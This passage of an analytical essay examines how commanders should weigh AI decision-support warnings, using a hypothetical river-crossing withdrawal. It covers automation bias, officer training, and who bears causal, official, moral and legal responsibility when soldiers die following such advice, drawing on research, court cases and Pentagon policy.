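One visible failure can have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people trust a system less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. For the best system in the test, one more false alarm would lower the chance that a warning is right only from 0.77 to 0.76. A commander who stopped listening to the system because of that false alarm would be ignoring most of the evidence. But if she learned that decoys had caused the failure and that the enemy had plenty more of them, she would have good reason to lower her trust much further.

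The order in which people see information may matter too. In both aircraft studies, participants answered before seeing any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. This probably made some of them more reluctant to change their minds. A commander who sees the system's recommendation first might instead build her own view around it. Chivvis and Kavanagh mention anchoring (fixating on the option presented first) and recency bias (giving too much weight to whatever one heard last). Neither their exercise nor the aircraft studies compared different orders, so they don't show how large the effect would be at the crossing. The main reason to have the staff write its estimate first is to keep that estimate independent.

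### Training and design

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to rely on it too much than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn scored people on their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among beginners and better judgment among people with more experience.

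The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. The study also compared different people and followed no one through training, so it can't show that a short course would make a particular officer overconfident. It does give armies a reason to test officers after a course instead of assuming that any instruction about AI helps.

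Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on practice so that users learn where a tool works well and where it fails. That seems a better aim than teaching general trust or suspicion, though they did not test the recommendation. The West Point results are encouraging for military education as a whole, but they don't show which part of it helped.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that software design reduced automation bias most when it made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The review is consistent with Palod and colleagues' finding that two-sided arguments helped people reject wrong answers.

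More information can reduce aversion to machine advice. In the Israeli experiments, it removed the preference for human sources. But an explanation that makes officers more willing to accept advice might also make them accept more bad advice. Before adopting such explanations, an army should test their effect on true and false warnings separately. If they raised acceptance of both by the same amount, whether they saved lives would depend on how many of the warnings were true.

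An army could train for both errors by mixing true and false warnings in its exercises and scoring officers on how they respond to each. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. The share of false warnings would have to be close to what officers can expect in war, because if half the warnings in training were false, officers would learn to reject a system that is right 77% of the time. The exercises should also include some warnings that no available check could settle, since training only on errors that a careful officer can spot would not prepare the commander for the crossing.

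## Who is responsible when soldiers die on a machine's advice

Suppose the commander follows the advice and it is wrong. The company digs in at the crossing, the main attack comes over a bridge 20 kilometres away, and 300 soldiers die, including most of the company. The army opens an inquiry, and the families ask who is responsible. They could mean several things by "responsible", and the answer may be a different person for each meaning.

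### Four kinds of responsibility

Anything that helped to bring about the deaths is causally responsible for them. The enemy killed the soldiers, but the commander's order put the company where it was, and she would not have given it without the system's warning. If decoys fooled the system, the people who set them out contributed too. Software can be a cause in the same way fog can. Even if the machine caused the deaths, the inquiry can't infer from that what anyone should have done differently.

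Responsibility of office comes with a job. The commander has to report what happened, answer the families' questions and put right what she can, even if she did nothing wrong. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a ship's captain whom the US Navy relieves of command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin. This example does involve some fault on her part, since the Navy, Filler adds, removes captains for failing to build crews that can act responsibly without them.

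Whether a person deserves blame depends on what she knew, could have found out and could have done. If the commander knew that 77% of such warnings were right, looked for a plan that would lose fewer soldiers and found none, she was unlucky. If she never asked how often the warnings were right, she deserves blame. She would deserve it even if the attack had come at the crossing, though nobody would then have opened an inquiry. Others may deserve blame too, such as an officer who approved the system because it was 94.5% accurate overall and kept quiet about its false alarms.

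A person or institution is legally liable if the law allows a court or other authority to impose a consequence on them. A state may owe a soldier's widow a pension even when nobody was at fault, and a person who behaved badly may have broken no law.

So the commander could have to answer for the loss of the company even though she deserves no blame, while an official she has never met, who deserves a great deal of blame, doesn't have to answer to anyone.

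### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then harms someone, blaming either of them seems unfair, but there is nobody else to blame.

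Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), before he and Henschke wrote about soldiers under machine command. He considered who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that chooses its own targets. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it would sometimes choose badly, and they could not have foreseen each choice. The officer who sent it into battle did not pick the target, and the more independent the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame him. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought fighting a just war requires somebody who can be held responsible for the killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

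A human reads the recommendation from the brigade's system and gives the order, and many people assume that this makes someone responsible for the resulting deaths.

Simpson disagrees, and he begins with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. He imagines a later version that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds at very short range, and that fires only while an operator holds down a button. She formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them, so he doubts that she is responsible in the way that would make her liable for mistakes.

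Simpson thinks surprising advice puts a commander in a similar position even when she has more time. She is free to refuse, but the consequences may be severe, and all she has to go on is the system's general reliability. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved the system. He concludes that she is not to blame as long as she follows their guidance, and that any blame belongs mostly to the individuals or institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use.

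Simpson extends this to advice that the commander's own staff might have given, and adds that she would lose her claim to praise when a plan succeeds. He holds that somebody is always responsible, even if only an institution. The gap he describes is therefore in blameworthiness, since soldiers could die from a mistake that nobody deserves blame for.

### Whether the commander escapes blame

The commander usually knows more than how reliable the system is in general. She may know that the enemy has used decoys all week, or that the drone filmed the far bank in poor light. She can also rerun the forecast without the drone video or send a patrol. If a scout told her that the vehicles across the river were made of plywood, and she ignored him, it would be strange to excuse her because the system had passed its tests.

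The commander also has more power to refuse than the operator holding down the button, since she may have two hours to decide and the operator has five seconds. Severe consequences don't remove her responsibility either, because commanders face them in most serious decisions. Simpson's comparison becomes more convincing as time runs out. If the warning appears when the company's last vehicle is already passing the crossing, she can do little more than accept or reject it, and the inquiry should ask why it reached her so late.

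His argument about testing is stronger. A brigade commander can't run a thousand practice withdrawals to measure a false-alarm rate, and she should be able to rely on the people whose job that is. But they can't do the rest of the calculation for her, because the chance that a warning is right also depends on how often the main attack comes at crossings her staff has dismissed, and the threshold depends on what the company is carrying that night and how many soldiers could escape. Approving a system for use doesn't mean approving each of its recommendations, so somebody in the brigade has to combine the test results with the local facts.

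The testers may also be too weak to bear the responsibility Simpson gives them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the systems it covers work as expected "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds. If testers report that they lack the means to measure false alarms, the blame should pass to whoever fields the system anyway.

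The "integrators" who fit a system into an existing organisation are easy to overlook. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes them from the developers who create the system and the people who use it. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a brigade headquarters has integrators too. Suppose the developer warns in the manual that the system ranks plans without counting casualties, and the integrators leave this off the commander's screen. The developer has disclosed the problem and the commander had no reason to suspect it, so the integrators' omission may have got the company killed.

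Blaming institutions more doesn't require blaming commanders less, though Simpson describes blame as moving from commanders towards institutions. If a tester hid the false alarms and the commander ignored her scout, both deserve blame. The test results excuse the commander only if she had good reason to believe them and the fault lay in something she could not have checked.

Still, sometimes nobody will be to blame. Even the best system in the earlier test gave 27 false warnings for every 90 true ones, so some companies will die needlessly even if everyone tests, approves and uses such a system carefully. The same is true of careful plans based on human intelligence. An army shouldn't blame someone who did nothing wrong just because the loss is terrible.

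A more worrying case is when many people make small mistakes. The developer rounds up a figure, the tester has the same officer play the enemy in 30 exercises, the integrator drops a warning, and the commander decides against a patrol. Each mistake may seem too small to punish, although together they cost 300 lives. An army can partly prevent this by assigning each check to a particular person before the war, so that anyone who leaves one out has failed to do their job.

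### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has nearly the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the institution behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

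One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor partly because a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but explanations that stop at human error leave out how the design of the equipment and the division of work made those mistakes more likely.

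Even when no automation is involved, a military can blame the officer closest to the event for the deaths of its own troops. In July 1945 a Japanese submarine sank the American cruiser *Indianapolis*. About 880 of her nearly 1,200 crew died, many of them in the water because the Navy did not notice for days that she was missing. Naval intelligence had known of submarines along her route but had not told her captain, Charles McVay. The Navy court-martialled McVay and convicted him of endangering his ship by failing to zigzag. His orders had left zigzagging to his discretion, and the submarine's commander testified that it would have made no difference. Congress passed a resolution clearing McVay in 2000, more than 30 years after he killed himself.

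Whether the commander at the crossing is in a crumple zone depends on how much control she had, not just on whether she gave the order. She had real control if she had time to think, knew the false-alarm rate and could refuse without being punished. An army could take much of that control away without changing her formal authority, for example by withholding the test results, or by sending her 40 recommendations an hour and expecting her to approve nearly all of them. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher quoted by Military Times, told the congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

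People below the commander may be even more exposed to blame. An inquiry could fault the duty officer who entered the patrol reports, or the company's captain for not leaving sooner, although neither chose the plan.

Elish and Simpson could both be right, since she describes where blame tends to fall and he argues about where it should fall. He also sees that an army might take advantage of this difference by putting an operator at the button, so that it can hold an individual liable and avoid responsibility as an institution. He thinks this would be exploitative.

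### Command that cannot be delegated

Filler thinks any accountability gap around military AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Commanders may delegate a task to a subordinate or to software, but not responsibility for it. He worries that confidence scores and approval procedures will work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that the violence was technically authorised and not really theirs. Senior leaders may also plead ignorance so that people further down take the blame, much as Elish fears.

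This argument is convincing about responsibility of office. The commander can't refer the families to the software company for answers. But it doesn't follow that she deserves blame whenever the software is wrong, and treating responsibility and blame as the same thing would itself help to create a crumple zone.

Filler also says that commanders may not ethically use a system they can't reliably understand in its context, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be better than an advanced but inscrutable one. This seems to forbid following the recommendation at the crossing. But he adds that a commander who rejects AI that could reasonably protect friendly forces may share the guilt for the deaths that follow, even if the AI is less proven than the human alternative, so refusing the recommendation seems blameworthy too.

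They are more compatible if understanding a system means knowing how it performs and when it fails, but not necessarily how it reaches its answers. Filler's emphasis on foreseeing a weapon's effects suggests something like this. Good evidence about false alarms at dismissed crossings could then be enough, unless the enemy had changed conditions so much that the evidence no longer applied.

He accepts that even a justified order leaves the commander with a "moral remainder", something she has to live with. If she followed the advice expecting to save lives and 300 soldiers died instead, she may owe the families a visit and an honest account, whatever the inquiry decides about blame.

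Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a more practical safeguard, in which the Pentagon would name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement where AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Their proposal doesn't cover orders that risk a force's own troops, but an army could extend it to such orders.

In the brigade, the record would presumably name the commander, which would change little because she already answers for the order. Naming someone would help more in a large headquarters, where a recommendation passes through many hands and each officer may assume that another has checked it. But a record with only one name for each decision could make that person officially responsible for failures they had little control over. The record should also name whoever certified the false-alarm rate and whoever chose the system's objective, along with the version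 of the software they examined.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable reasoning traces and logs. Filler is right that such records provide evidence but don't establish who is accountable. A written trace may also be wrong about how the system reached its answer, so the inquiry would often learn more from the inputs, the displayed probability and the time the commander gave the order.

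### When avoiding blame costs lives

A commander who thinks about a later inquiry may choose differently from one who thinks only about deaths. Accepted military standards protect her if she follows her own judgment, but if she follows the machine, she may have to explain why she left 120 soldiers behind against her staff's advice.

Suppose she estimates her chance of losing her command after each outcome. The table shows two imaginary armies, one that protects officers who follow doctrine and one that protects those who follow approved software.

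| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Refuses right advice | Refuses wrong advice | Following is safer for her career above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army that protects doctrine | 10% | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Army that protects approved software | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.10 |

Both choices carry the same risk to her career when the probability that the system is right equals the value in the last column. Based on the original table of deaths, following the system's recommendation saves lives when that probability is above 0.68.

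In the army that protects doctrine, a commander has a 26% chance of losing her command if she follows advice that is 80% likely to be right, and a 16% chance if she refuses. Refusing is safer for her but adds 44 expected deaths. She can lose her command even if she follows advice that is right, because about 80 soldiers die in front of witnesses and nobody can identify the soldiers it saved.

The other army has the opposite problem. If the system has only a one in three chance of being right, she faces a 7% risk by following it and a 30% risk by refusing. This gives her a strong personal reason to follow it, even though doing so adds about 133 expected deaths. Simpson's view that she escapes blame when she uses the system as directed could produce this incentive if an army made it a rule and also punished refusals.

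Few commanders would consciously trade their soldiers' lives for their careers. But when the probability is uncertain, fear of an inquiry could affect how an honest commander estimates it.

Outsiders may not assign blame as commanders expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as if they were jurors, a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, the doctor looked less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce how liable the doctor looked.

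That is some evidence that refusing unorthodox advice is not always safe. But military boards consist of officers who know the doctrine, and no doctor in the experiment had to sacrifice one patient for others.

An army could reduce the conflict by adjusting the penalties. If it judged commanders only by results, the penalty for wrongly following advice would have to be a little over twice the penalty for wrongly refusing it, because the harms are 260 and 120 deaths. A 65% chance of dismissal for wrongly following and a 30% chance for wrongly refusing, with no chance of dismissal after a right decision, would give a threshold of 0.68. But this would still punish officers for bad luck, and the next crossing would need a different ratio because the harms would differ.

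It would be fairer to judge the commander by whether her order was reasonable given what she knew. She would then have no reason to refuse good advice merely because it might turn out badly. But she would supply much of the evidence about her own reasoning and could report a probability that suited her choice. The log should therefore record the testers' figures and the staff's estimate before she decides.

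Vendors have reasons to avoid blame, and their claims can be hard to disprove. Müller and colleagues point out that users can see when secret codes have failed, because the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, but nobody can know what would have happened without a decision to go to war. After the loss at the crossing, the vendor could claim that the enemy had planned to attack there but changed their minds when they saw the company of soldiers. The army would need captured plans or prisoners' accounts to disprove this, so it should not let the vendor decide which warnings count as false.

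### Feeling responsible

A person can be fully responsible for an order without feeling responsible. At the crossing, a commander who feels that the decision belongs to the system may put less effort into checking it.

In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack. In the difficult trials, an attack risked harming people other than the enemy. The cadets made some decisions alone, some with an AI that tended to recommend attacking, and some with an AI that tended to recommend restraint. The advice influenced their choices in the difficult trials, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI.

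By an indirect measure, however, the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, was stronger in the morally difficult trials. Psychologists can estimate this feeling from how short the interval between an action and its effect seems to a person. The cadets may have felt closely connected to their actions while also thinking that someone or something else shared the responsibility.

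The experiment compared AI advice with no advice, so a human adviser might have reduced the cadets' feeling of responsibility just as much. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a game about dividing money to compare decisions shared by two people with decisions shared by a person and a computer. They found no difference in how responsible or guilty people felt. Dividing small sums is very different from sending soldiers to their deaths, but the result is a reason not to assume that machines relieve people of guilt more than other people do.

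Neither experiment shows that feeling less responsible leads to worse orders. A commander overwhelmed by guilt might refuse good advice because she can't bear to choose which company to sacrifice. A more useful experiment would test whether officers who feel less responsible also ask fewer questions about the system's record, send fewer patrols or spend less time looking for a plan that loses fewer soldiers.

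### The law on a force's own losses

Under the international law doctrine of "command responsibility", a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by troops under her control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. People who use the term after a military disaster may instead mean responsibility of office. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. The company at the crossing committed no crime, so this doctrine doesn't make the commander liable for its loss. The law of war has many rules about civilians and prisoners but very few about how many of her own soldiers a commander may risk.

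National military law can punish her for neglecting her duty, but not merely for losing soldiers. In July 2008, insurgents in Afghanistan nearly overran a new American outpost at Wanat and killed nine soldiers. An investigation led by a Marine general found fault with the company, battalion and brigade commanders, and the Army reprimanded them. The Army withdrew the reprimands in 2010 after another general, Charles Campbell, concluded that the officers had been neither negligent nor derelict. The two generals reached opposite conclusions about the same deaths even though the case involved no opaque software.

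Courts have also tried to avoid judging commanders by hindsight. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered massive destruction in northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. They did not come as he had feared. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on that one, because he could honestly have concluded from the facts as they appeared to him that the destruction was necessary. The case concerned harm to civilians, but an inquiry into the crossing could reasonably apply the same standard to a commander who misjudged where the enemy would go.

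When a system is opaque, it is hard to say what the commander ought to have known under that standard. She couldn't have known why the system predicted an attack, but she could have known that about 23% of such warnings were false if the figure was in her briefing papers. If the army classified the figure and kept it from her, she was not at fault.

The rules on compensation for families vary by country. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims over British soldiers killed in Iraq. Some had died in lightly protected Land Rovers, and one in a Challenger tank that another British tank had fired on. The tank claims alleged, among other failures, that the ministry had not provided adequate technology for identifying friendly vehicles. The ministry relied on combat immunity, a rule that bars negligence claims over the conduct of fighting. By four votes to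 three, the judges let the claims continue because the immunity did not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made well away from the battlefield.

On that reasoning, a British family would probably fail if it challenged the order given during the withdrawal, but it might do better by arguing that the ministry had bought a forecasting system without testing it properly. The case would then focus on the people who approved the system, and Simpson thinks blame should move to them. But the court only allowed the claims to go forward, and it warned judges to be careful about interfering with military and political decisions.

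An American family probably couldn't sue the government over either decision. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries to service members that arise from their service. The ruling covered the death of a soldier in a barracks fire. The family can receive military benefits without proving fault, but it can't use a lawsuit to find out who approved the software.

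Suing the software company would also be difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which followed the death of a Marine pilot who could not escape his sinking helicopter, the Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against claims about design defects. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A company might struggle to use this defence for a system that learned its behaviour from data, since nobody specified how it would respond to a river crossing. Courts would have to decide whether approved requirements for the system's general performance were precise enough.

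It is therefore quite possible for several people to deserve blame for the company's loss while no court can hold any of them liable.

### Directive 3000.09

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that it doesn't cover decision-support systems, including those that give commanders ranked courses of action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. Those definitions depend on who selects a target, and a recommendation to leave a company at a crossing doesn't involve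 selecting one.

President Trump ordered a revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update respecting the chain of command, and required a review every year after. It did not require the update to cover decision support. It says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that sentence is about free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, not about soldiers who die on a machine's advice.

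On 16 September, Military Times still cited the 2023 directive and mentioned no replacement. No known reliable public report shows that the department has issued one, so the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe appears to remain. Some of the new rules may be secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. It also says that relying on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

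Congress may act first. The Senate committee's draft bill would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Liang, the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate's language may not become law. Many of the Senate bill's detailed requirements, such as a way for operators to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets, would help little at the crossing.

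A planned repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses could be more useful there. If it covered decision support, and brigades reported false warnings even when nobody died, the next commander would have a false-alarm rate from war as well as from exercises. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should say whether AI was involved. The army could also record this when it investigates its own soldiers' deaths.
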